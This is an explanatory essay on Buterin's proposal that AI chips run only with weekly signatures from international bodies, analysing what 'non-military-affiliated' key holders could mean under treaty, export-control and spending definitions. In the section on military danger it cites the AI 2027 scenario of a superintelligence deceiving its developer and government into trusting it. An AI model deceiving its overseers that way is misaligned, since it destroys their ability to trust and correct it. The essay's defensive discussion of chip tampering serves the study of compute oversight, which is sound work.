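# Defining and excluding military-affiliated holders of AI compute authorization keys

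## The proposal for weekly signatures that keep AI hardware running

An authorization key for AI hardware is a secret cryptographic key whose signature the hardware needs to keep running. The key holder, whoever controls the key, can stop the hardware by declining to sign. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a worldwide scheme of this kind in his essay *d/acc* on 5 January 2025. Industrial AI hardware would run only while it received all three signatures required each week from major international bodies. At least one of the signing bodies would have to be "non-military-affiliated", a phrase Buterin did not define.

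The clause matters because each signing body could halt most of the world's compute, here meaning the processing power of AI chips in industrial data centres. Yet no court has interpreted the clause and no state has applied it. Anyone defining it has to reason by analogy from laws that already separate military from civilian, such as export controls, which nobody wrote with compute keys in mind.

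### Digital signatures and licences that expire

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a private key. The private key *sk* stays secret, while anyone may have the matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns either "accept" or "reject". Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes. If someone changes a single character of the message, the old σ fails. A signature proves where a message came from but does not hide its contents.

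A chip can run the same check. The manufacturer writes the public key into memory that later owners cannot alter, and the chip does not act on any message that fails verification. Many processors already check their firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, this way at start-up. An owner who extracts the public key from the chip cannot use it to forge signatures. To cheat, the owner would have to replace the stored key or bypass the circuit that checks signatures.

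A licence adds a time limit to the signed message, which authorizes the hardware to run only until a certain date. If no new message arrives by then, the chip stops or slows drastically. Because this requires no stop command, an owner cannot keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the network.

The owner could defeat such a licence by feeding the chip an old one again or by turning back its clock. Designers can prevent reuse with a counter that only goes up. The chip records the number of the latest licence it accepted and rejects anything older. Designers can prevent clock tampering with either a clock that the owner cannot reach or a running count of the operations the chip has performed since its last licence.

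### What Buterin proposed

Buterin's d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", is a programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. Critics concerned with AI safety told him that this would suit a world with fifty years to spare, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his earlier writing, and in the 2025 essay he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

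His first answer was liability, the duty to pay for damage. He would place it on the users of AI, the companies that deploy and develop it, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. He would turn to the signature scheme if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

The proposal is meant to enable what he calls a soft pause, which would cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years during a critical period. He suggests that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. He mentions earlier ideas for a pause, including a hardware register and location checks, and presents signatures as a more advanced approach.

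Each industrial machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only with "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". The chip would check each body's signature on that week's message against the body's public key. This is the strictest case of a k-of-n rule, which requires signatures from k of the n key holders, so any one holder could stop the machine by withholding its signature. A two-year pause would require at least one holder to do so each week for about 104 weeks.

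The signatures would also be device-independent. The weekly message would contain no serial number, owner or country, so the signatures that keep one machine running would work for every other machine. Buterin calls the result all-or-nothing. If the message identified the device, the holders could keep a favoured data centre running while the rest shut down.

Device-independence guarantees that a copied signature works everywhere, but not that everyone gets a copy. Three holders could conspire to sign in secret and give the signatures to one friendly operator, who would have every reason to keep them private. Buterin's optional extra would close this gap by having the hardware require a zero-knowledge proof (a short mathematical proof that a statement is true, which reveals nothing else) that the holders had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers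 maintain. Anyone could then copy them from the ledger.

Buterin aims to be able to cut the world's compute by 90 to 99% and no more, partly because the scheme excludes consumer devices. He wants no kill switches in laptops and no draconian pressure on small countries, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the rule to home computers. A refusal to sign stops only licensed machines, so they would have to supply 90 to 99% of the world's compute to meet his target. Buterin writes of manufacturers equipping hardware as they produce it, so the licensed share would start close to zero, and a pause would become more effective only as data centres replaced their stock.

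He lists as advantages that an unused button does developers little harm and that inspectors could verify it with random visits. He also argues that a technical stop is harder to make exceptions to than a legal one, since a government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own armed forces. He contrasts this with export controls, which rely on trusting one's own side, and would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing". He concedes that the scheme has gaps and can only be a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

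One critic told Buterin that a pause on this scale was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, because the important decisions would come before the dangerous period and a country that wanted to defect would need months to manufacture new hardware. The point about hardware holds only if nobody can disable the trusted chip inside machines already in service.

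Buterin returned to the politics of pausing AI development on 28 November 2026 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause together near the point of danger, and release a safe system just before their rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this is a gentler version of the jingoistic case for racing, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that he suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) across jurisdictions. The 2025 scheme divides control over chips instead of models, but it reflects the same distrust of any single controller.

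### How far the hardware has come

In 2024, before Buterin's essay, the researcher James Petrie published a design for "offline licensing", in which an AI chip shuts down unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Petrie argued that a firmware update could add this to existing chips, provided they already verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure permanent memory. If he is right, the share *s* could rise much faster than new production alone would allow. In 2025 Petrie and others described a more elaborate design, in which a separate secure processor supervises the AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

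The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, takes a more modest approach. The House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025) lists the mechanisms that would satisfy the bill: audits at the buyer's site, certificates from a US-headquartered company, location checks in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server, or others that the Secretary of Commerce approves. It does not name expiring licences. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors.

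Since then the bill's backers have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In June Representative Huizenga (2026) filed a chip-security amendment that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms. By July the Senate's managers planned to include the act in their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. In the second half of November negotiators were still working on the final text, which was due in December.

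Even if it passes, the act will differ greatly from Buterin's scheme. The March version, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, not to those that stay in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of Defense on the requirement, which gives a military department a say in the design from the start. Buterin's scheme relies on random inspections, but Rehman, who claims no legal training, points out that the act's inspections are optional and only "periodic", which lets a smuggler move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

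The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's word is the only evidence, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked. His account also covers only tracking. A chip that reports its location needs some of the same parts as a licensed chip, such as protected firmware, but it does not have to stop working without authorization. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No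 Spyware."

Researchers, too, treat location verification as the nearer goal. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a key proposal for enforcing export controls and examines its cost and viability. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for checking what a data centre computes, which a negotiated pause would also need, are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty signed today would mean switching data centres off and sending inspectors.

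Cryptography news from the first days of December 2026 bears on which signatures such a chip should accept. US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not publish the details. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of signature (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Experts who spoke to Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

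Anyone who could forge all three signatures could keep every machine running through a pause, and a public key burned into a chip is permanent unless the designers provide a way to replace it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and urges organizations to move to them faster. Anyone designing a licensing chip now would have good reason to use them from the start.

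### What the clause leaves open

Buterin's proposal calls for signatures from "major international bodies", "including at least one non-military-affiliated". The other signers may therefore have military ties, and Buterin evidently expects that some will. The phrase "major international bodies" seems to rule out a national ministry, but it covers organizations as different as NATO, the World Health Organization and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Buterin names no candidates. It is also unclear whether a body must be based on a treaty between states, or whether a private federation or a multinational company would qualify.

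"Military" might cover only armed forces and their commands, or it might also include defence ministries, civilian laboratories that design warheads, or intelligence services. "Affiliated" is even broader, and can describe anything from ownership to a research contract or a few officers on loan.

On the narrowest reading, the phrase excludes only bodies that are part of a military organization. Few plausible candidates are, so the condition would be easy to meet and would achieve almost nothing. The widest reading excludes any body with a tie to a state that has an army, which would rule out almost every intergovernmental organization. A workable definition has to fall between these. Buterin included the condition because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, but he doesn't indicate where the definition should fall.

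He does not say who would judge, either. It could be the states that set up the scheme, the other key holders, a court, or the manufacturers who write the public keys into the chips. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, September 2026) reports that experts in the wider debate were still considering who would decide on an emergency stop. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) complains that most proposals leave selective action to government or industry, citing a House bill of July 2026, and favors mechanical breakers that cut the power automatically.

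Chips stay in service for years, and a body with no military ties when it receives its key may later sign a contract with a defence ministry or appoint a serving general as its director. Buterin does not say whether the condition applies only at the appointment or again with every weekly signature. The hardware could not detect such a change, because a chip can verify that a particular key produced a signature but not who controls the key.

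## What a non-military signature can and cannot prevent

Buterin never sets out an argument for the non-military condition, but his essay contains most of the premises for one. He claims that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments exempt their own militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. A further premise, inferred because the condition would serve no purpose without it, is that a body without military ties would refuse to sign in cases where a military would carry on. Together, these premises imply that every authorization should need the signature of at least one body without military ties.

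### The danger from militaries

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that militaries would "realistically" be the actors behind a superintelligence catastrophe. He cites the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and the last half-century of biosecurity, in which he thinks militaries proved mistake-prone and willing to do frightening things. He doesn't estimate how much likelier militaries are than anyone else to cause such a catastrophe. He also suggests that gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous), which several major governments funded, may have caused the Covid pandemic. If it did, publicly funded science can be as dangerous as a military.

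*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a fictional developer called OpenBrain that races ahead, mistakenly believing it has made its systems safe. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a reply to Buterin's critique of the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) wrote that things look grim for humanity once the company that built the first superintelligence and the US government both trust it while it is deceiving them. If the danger arises this way, without any reckless act by the military, the signer most needs independence from the developer.

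Buterin's defenders can answer that developers and militaries are now hard to tell apart. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and that national security agencies use them for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. So a catastrophe that begins in a company may well begin with a military supplier. But this answer saves the premise by counting much of the AI industry as military, which leaves fewer bodies that can meet the non-military condition.

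A military might also be more cautious than a civilian key holder. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons, as the compliance vendor Modulos notes in *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*. Few civilian bodies routinely seek permission in a comparable way. However, the directive covers weapons, not the training of general-purpose models, and the Pentagon pushed against restrictions in its dealings with Anthropic. In a 2026 statement reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, its head, Pete Hegseth, demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose. A military that thought its rival was winning might still vote for a pause out of self-interest, which is the idea behind giving keys to rival militaries instead of excluding them.

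### Exemptions from safety rules

European law largely supports Buterin's claim that governments exempt their own forces. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body does the work. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* adds that this includes private bodies, so the exclusion covers a contractor as well as the ministry that hired it. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely, as the European Commission (2025) explains. It also excludes national security activities, on the understanding that states conduct them in line with human rights law.

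The AI Act's exemption, however, depends on how a system is used, not on the organization. A military contractor must still obey the Act when it sells a system to civilian customers, so Buterin exaggerates when he says that the military's close partners escape regulation. Legal scholars also expect disputes over where the line falls. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, argues that the Act's treatment of national security risks further legal uncertainty.

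Militaries' own rules don help with a pause, because a defence establishment that writes its own standards can usually waive them, and Buterin wants someone outside it to be able to say no. Defenders of the exemption point to these rules. One of them, Gambula, called defence procurement, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory" in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act leaves a gap for military AI entering civilian life*. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks military AI is lawless.

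### Whether a civilian body would refuse

A body without military ties has one less motive to continue, but it may have many others. It may fear the economic damage of shutting down most of the world's data centres, or its budget may depend on states that want to continue. It may also believe that the warning is false. This last possibility is the most troubling, because in Kokotajlo's scenario the AI has persuaded corporate and political leaders to trust it, and civilian officials are no harder to persuade than generals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented on Kokotajlo's post that even Covid did not lead to a shutdown of gain-of-function research.

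A lone refuser would also have to be very steady, because its refusal must last for the whole pause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a single holder has a 99% chance of withstanding the pressure in any given week, and that the weeks are independent. Its chance of holding out for all 104 weeks of a two-year pause is then 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35%.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 also complicates the premise, because an organization with deep military ties refused a military's demand. Platformer reported that the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to accept "all lawful use" of Claude and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for compelling production, or to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic held out, and Buterin publicly urged it not to back down, according to DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House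 clash*. The Pentagon later applied the label. A strict non-military test would have excluded Anthropic despite its refusal, though the case is only an analogy because Anthropic is a company and not an international body.

Excluding military-affiliated bodies makes a pause more likely if the non-military bodies that hold the keys instead are more likely to refuse to sign, even if they are not certain to. If they are less likely to refuse, the exclusion makes a pause less likely. Nobody has evidence either way, because no organization has ever faced this choice.

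Even a body that would refuse at the right moment is a worry, because it would hold a weekly veto over most of the world's AI computing. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, Buterin put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 8 or 9%, but said he took just as seriously the danger of putting all the power into one organization. His design limits the power of a key holder, who must refuse every data centre or none and so cannot favour one over another.

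A key holder could refuse to sign for selfish reasons. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, pointed out under Kokotajlo's post that the permanent members of the UN Security Council veto resolutions to protect themselves and their allies. A key holder's refusal would have larger consequences than a Security Council veto, because it would stop the machines rather than leave things as they are.

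### What device-independence already does

Most of the scheme's protection against military exemptions comes from its device-independent signatures, not from the non-military clause. Whoever holds the keys, a valid set of signatures obtained for an army's data centre also works for everybody else. Buterin credits this all-or-nothing hardware, not the choice of signers, with making exemptions for militaries difficult. In December 2025, he again called for a "pause button" in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt the building of data centres, and repeated the target of a 90 to 99% cut. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2025) mentions no condition about militaries in its account of his response.

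Again, the clause's effect can only be inferred. Suppose all three holders have military ties. They might agree to keep signing through a crisis and publish the signatures as usual. Every licensed machine in the world would then keep running, so nobody would have a special exemption, but there would be no pause. Or they might secretly sign for only their own machines. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a non-military holder could block either plan by refusing to sign. If the chips also required Buterin's optional proof of publication, secret signing would fail even without the clause, and the clause would guard only against a joint decision to continue.

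Neither device-independence nor the clause affects chips that lack the licensing circuit or whose owners have disabled it. Signing in advance is another gap, because a chip can check that a signature covers the current week but not when the holder produced it. If a non-military body signed a year's messages in one sitting, for convenience or under threat, it could not withhold authorization until the signed messages ran out.

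Some states may never join. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the United States, China, Russia and others would each have a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium, and that complying governments could not enforce it on a large one that defected. Buterin's reply is that a defector would need months to manufacture new hardware. That delay helps against a state that starts manufacturing late, but not against one that has been making its own unlicensed chips all along.

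### How many non-military holders a rule needs

Whether one non-military holder is enough depends on the signing threshold. A *k*-of-*n* rule requires signatures from *k* of the *n* holders, of whom *m* have military affiliations. The worst case, assumed here, is that all *m* act together.

The affiliated holders can authorize the hardware by themselves if they have *k* signatures among them. To prevent this, *m* must be less than *k*.

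The *m* holders can halt the hardware by themselves if the other *n* − *m* holders are too few to supply *k* signatures. To prevent this, *m* must be at most *n* − *k*.

| Rule | Most affiliated holders that cannot authorize alone (*k* − 1) | Most affiliated holders that cannot halt alone (*n* − *k*) | Fewest non-military holders that can block an authorization (*n* − *k* + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
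| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Buterin's requirement that "at least one" holder be non-military is sufficient under a 3-of-3 threshold, because the affiliated holders are always one signature short. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, two affiliated holders can authorize the chips even if the third holder refuses. Relaxing the threshold to make the system more reliable would therefore make the clause ineffective, even if its wording stayed the same.

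Requiring unanimity has a drawback, shown by the zero in the table. The clause allows two of the three holders to have military ties, and either could stop all licensed machines by refusing to sign. Refusing would ordinarily hurt a military too, because its own licensed machines would stop. But a military with a stock of unlicensed chips could keep computing while the licensed machines of its rivals and the civilian economy stopped, and a non-military co-signer could not prevent this.

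Every threshold involves this trade-off, because the numbers in the second and third columns always add up to *n* − 1. Raising *k* by one protects against one more affiliated holder that wants to continue, but one fewer that wants to halt. A bare majority such as 3-of-5 protects equally against both. Buterin presumably chose unanimity because he fears a failure to pause more than an unnecessary pause.

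Accidental failures matter as well as deliberate plots. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025), written for a different purpose, assumes that each key holder has an independent 10% chance of "breaking", which covers both lost keys and refusals to sign. On that assumption, a 3-of-3 system has a 27.1% chance of halting (1 − 0.9³), because it halts if any holder breaks. A 5-of-7 system halts only if three or more holders break, which has a 2.6% chance. The 10% figure is illustrative, but the gap between the two results would be wide at any plausible figure.

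### When a holder hides its ties

The table assumes that everyone knows which holders have military ties. A hidden affiliation is a military or intelligence tie that a key holder, or someone within it, conceals. Suppose, for illustration only, that each apparently non-military holder has a 20% chance of having one. Estimating the real chance is a separate problem.

Under 3-of-3, the guarantee fails only if every apparently non-military holder is secretly affiliated. If each such holder independently has a 0.2 chance of being affiliated, the chance of failure is 0.2 with one holder, 0.04 with two, and 0.008 with three. Adding a second non-military seat, which Buterin's wording permits but does not require, would therefore cut the chance of failure to a fifth.

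The multiplication is valid only if the risks are independent. Buterin warns that real key holders have "common mode failures" because they may collude, or somebody may coerce or hack all of them in the same way. Suppose half of each holder's 20% risk is a 10% chance that one government has secretly compromised every holder. If no government has done so, each holder has an independent one-in-nine chance of being compromised, which keeps each holder's total risk at 20%. The guarantee then fails with probability 0.111 for two holders and 0.101 for three. The third holder adds almost nothing, and the probability for three is more than twelve times the 0.008 expected if the risks were independent. Choosing holders from different countries, with different funders and different recruitment, would help more than adding similar ones.

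Lower thresholds are riskier when a scheme has only the minimum number of non-military seats. If each apparently non-military holder has an independent 20% chance of being secretly affiliated, a 2-of-3 scheme with one openly affiliated holder has a 36% chance of failure, because both of the others must be genuine. Under 5-of-7 with four openly affiliated holders, the chance rises to 48.8%, because all three of the others must be genuine. Filling all seven seats with apparently non-military bodies reduces it to about 0.5%, because at least five of them would have to be secretly affiliated.

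### Outsiders on blockchain security councils

Buterin had already dealt with a similar problem in rollups, which are networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and report the results back to it. While a rollup's software is young, a "security council" of key holders can usually override the code in case of bugs, so the company running the rollup could steal its users' money if it controlled the council. *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (Buterin, 2022) therefore called for at least eight members, a threshold of at least 75%, and a "quorum-blocking group" from outside the organization that runs the rollup. On a 6-of-8 council, that group needs at least three members (*n* − *k* + 1).

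Here Buterin tied the number of outsiders to the threshold. The AI clause does not, but when all three holders must sign, any one of them is a quorum-blocking group, so "at least one" may be the same idea applied to a smaller council. To keep the protection under any threshold, a designer could use the older wording and require that non-military holders be able to block a quorum.

The current criteria come from *The Stages Framework* by L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups. The framework keeps the eight members and the 75% threshold, and counts several keys held by one entity as a single key. It calls for members who are "decentralized and diverse enough", possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and for public names or pseudonyms. It does not repeat the requirement for a blocking group of outsiders. The rule about duplicate keys would carry over well to AI hardware, where two international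 bodies controlled by one government should count as one.

Requiring unanimity can be a weakness on these councils. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes how the foundation behind the rollup OP Mainnet could have switched to a mode in which nobody else could challenge its results, submitted a false one, and bribed four of the thirteen council members to do nothing for seven days. Reversing the theft would have taken ten votes. If it had taken all thirteen, one bribe would have been enough. Inaction would have let that theft stand, whereas in Buterin's scheme it stops the chips. Bribing a holder to do nothing would therefore cause a pause, and anyone who wanted the chips to keep running would have to extract a signature.

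For the same reason, refusing to sign is easier than much of what rollups expect of their councils. On the rollup Starknet, three of twelve council members can in principle take over if the operator fails or censors users, but L2BEAT doubts in its *Stage 1 requirements update* that they could get the necessary machinery running in time. A key holder that wants a pause needs no such machinery. L2BEAT also proposed that a rollup's guarantees should hold even if its council became permanently inactive. A 3-of-3 licensing scheme could not meet that standard without giving up the pause, because every licensed machine would stop if the holders vanished.

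The councils have not solved the problem of deciding who is an outsider. Arbitrum, another rollup, checks the identity of its council members, but *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* concedes that a member who passes could still be a proxy for somebody else. At Base, a rollup launched by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Coinbase holds one of twelve keys and upgrades need nine, so any four of the eleven other holders can block one. On paper, this easily satisfies Buterin's rule. But Base's *Security Council* lists "strong alignment with Base's mission and values" among the selection criteria, and as of February 2026 its descriptions of ten of the eleven other holders mention some connection with Base. Most of the ten run or founded businesses in its ecosystem, one is a former core contributor, and another used to work in Coinbase's legal team. These connections don't prove that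 the holders would do as Coinbase wished. If they counted as affiliation, however, Coinbase and its affiliates would hold eleven of the twelve keys, two more than an upgrade needs.

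## What counts as military, and civilian agencies that do military work

A definition of "military" can use a status test or a function test. Under the status test, a body is military if it is legally part of the armed forces or subordinate to them. Under the function test, it is military if it does military work, whatever its legal status. Both tests include an infantry regiment and exclude a fisheries ministry, but only the function test includes a civilian department that makes warheads. A separate control test, based on whether a military can direct a body's decisions, belongs in the definition of "affiliated".

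Buterin proposed neither test. Lawyers and statisticians developed them for other purposes, such as deciding whom a soldier may attack, deciding what a company may export and measuring how much a country spends on its forces. A definition that works well for one of those purposes may work badly when applied to key holders.

### Armed forces in the law of war

Article 43 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides the clearest test of who counts as military. It defines a state's armed forces as all organized armed forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party". These forces must also have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Their members, except medical staff and chaplains, are combatants, which means they have the right to take part in the fighting and the enemy may attack them.

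The United States never ratified the protocol, but much the same definition applies as customary law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes it almost word for word from a 2005 study in which the International Committee of the Red Cross set out to summarize the consensus among states.

The definition normally excludes police forces. A state may incorporate a paramilitary or armed police agency into its armed forces, but it must then notify the other parties to the conflict. ICRC's *Armed forces* also treats such agencies as potentially part of the armed forces. A police force can therefore suddenly become military without any change in its officers' work.

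The main advantage of a status test for a key-holding scheme is that outsiders can usually apply it by reading a statute and an organization chart. But it doesn't cover people who equip an army without belonging to it, such as weapons designers. Read literally, it also excludes a civilian-run defence ministry, because the ministry is above the armed forces, not part of them or subordinate to them. Drafters would have to add defence ministries, and the agencies that report to them, to the clause by name.

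### Military end users in US export law

US export law combines the two tests. The main definition is in section 744.21 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. An exporter needs a licence to send certain goods to a "military end user" in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela, and to send anything the export regulations cover to one in Belarus or Russia.

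The definition names the national armed services ("army, navy, marine, air force, or coast guard"), the national guard, the national police and most government intelligence organizations. It also covers "any person or entity whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, so those outside the named institutions can qualify because of their function.

What counts as a military end use depends on eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, a catalogue of weapons and military equipment. An item has a military end use if it is built into something on the list, or if it supports the operation, maintenance, repair, development or production of something on the list. Fighter aircraft are on the list, so a company that overhauls their engines, intending to support their operation, is a military end user even when it buys goods for its civilian customers. The definition sets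 no minimum share of turnover, so a company that did this work for one month a year would arguably count too.

BIS can use such a broad definition because a mistake has limited consequences. The exporter can apply for a licence, although BIS starts from a presumption of denial, and a company that BIS has listed by name can ask for removal by showing that it is not a military end user. The published list is incomplete even for companies inside the countries concerned, so exporters have to judge unlisted customers themselves. An incomplete list would not work for key holders, because whoever writes a public key into a chip needs a definite answer about the holder's eligibility before the chip leaves the factory.

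*Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of certain cameras* (eCFR, current in August 2026) uses a nearly identical definition. For some specialized cameras, the definition applies to every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. US law therefore treats Denmark's national police as a military end user when they buy one of these cameras, although under Article 43 they are civilians unless Denmark incorporates them into its armed forces.

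BIS (2024) proposed dividing the single category of military end users after receiving many questions about how the controls applied to organizations that merely assist a military. "Military end users" would have meant the armed services, the national guard and anyone performing their functions, including mercenaries, paramilitaries and irregular forces. Organizations whose work supports military end uses, such as arms manufacturers and repair firms, would have become "military-support end users", with a lighter licence requirement. The police would have moved to their own category in a companion rule, and intelligence agencies to another category.

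The proposal apparently never took effect. It would have abolished the separate list of military end users, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulations checked on 26 August 2026, still included that list. The division remains useful for thinking about key holders because it separates two reasons for distrust. A rule that mentioned only "armed forces" would miss both mercenary companies, which fight without official status, and arms manufacturers, which don't fight but depend on those who do.

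### Counting military spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines military spending so that it can compare countries' military budgets. It aims to count spending on the armed forces, defence ministries, other government agencies engaged in defence projects, and military space activities. It includes paramilitary forces only if it judges them to be trained and equipped for military operations. It excludes civil defence and the cost of past wars, such as veterans' benefits.

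SIPRI's definition counts a heavily armed gendarmerie as military but not an ordinary constabulary. National police are military under the US export rule, civilian under Article 43 unless the state has incorporated them into its armed forces, and either under SIPRI's definition, depending on their training and equipment. The disagreement would matter if anyone proposed Interpol, whose members are national police forces, as a key holder.

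Because SIPRI measures spending, it can also count only part of an agency as military. If a department spends a third of its budget on weapons, SIPRI adds that third to the national total and treats the rest as civilian. A key holder cannot be divided this way, since it either signs or refuses. A drafter could instead exclude any body that spends more than a fixed share of its budget on military work. That rule would be simple to state but hard to check where weapons budgets are secret. It could also miss a body whose military work takes up a small share of a large budget but still has considerable influence on the people in charge.

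### China's rules on military users

China also bans exports to military users but does not define the term. Its export control law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020), instead defines military items and dual-use items. Military items are equipment, special production facilities and related goods, technology and services used for military purposes. Dual-use items have civilian uses but also have military uses or help raise military potential.

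In December 2024 China's commerce ministry prohibited exports of dual-use items "to U.S. military users or for military uses". The notice, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), does not define either phrase. In January 2026, after remarks by Japan's leader about Taiwan, the ministry announced a broader ban covering Japanese military users, military uses and any other users or uses that "could contribute to enhancing Japan's military capabilities" (MOFCOM, 2026). According to JETRO's *中国による日本向け両用品目の輸出管理強化措置* (2026), a law firm's report for Japan's trade promotion agency, this ban does not define a military user either, and it gives no criteria for the added phrase. The report suggests that the phrase could cover an item that a factory uses to make a weapon, even if the item never becomes part of it.

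The ministry soon read the phrase broadly. In February 2026, it cut off dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities, including a shipbuilding company in the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group (MOFCOM, 2026). The names reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China sanctions 50 Japanese companies* (2026) include the National Defense Academy, which trains officers, and the civilian space agency. The ministry put another 20 entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods or for what.

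*MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities* (Jiang and Xiong, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concedes that the watch-listed bodies are "not necessarily directly military in nature". It attributes the listings to the overlap between civilian and military technology. Car engines and chassis, for instance, can go into military vehicles, and some of the listed research institutes work on semiconductors or small drones. The ministry issued further lists in June and justified them by accusing Japan of accelerating its remilitarization (MOFCOM, 2026).

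The American and Chinese texts differ most in how close a link they require between a body's work and the military. The US rule covers those whose work is *intended* to support military end uses. The 2024 proposal would have covered those whose work *supports* such uses, whatever the intention. China covers anyone whose work *could contribute* to them. For example, a civilian weather service may publish forecasts that a navy also uses. The current US rule probably would not cover it, because it does not intend to support the navy. Under the 2024 proposal, its status would be open to argument. The Chinese wording would cover both the weather service and a steelworks, because neither could prove that its work could never help a military.

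China has kept its ban on dual-use exports to US military users while relaxing the rest of its restrictions on such exports to the United States. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, records that in November 2025 China suspended a general prohibition in the 2024 notice, but it lists no end date for the ban on military users. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 24 November that part of China's controls on dual-use exports to the United States would stay suspended until 27 January 2027.

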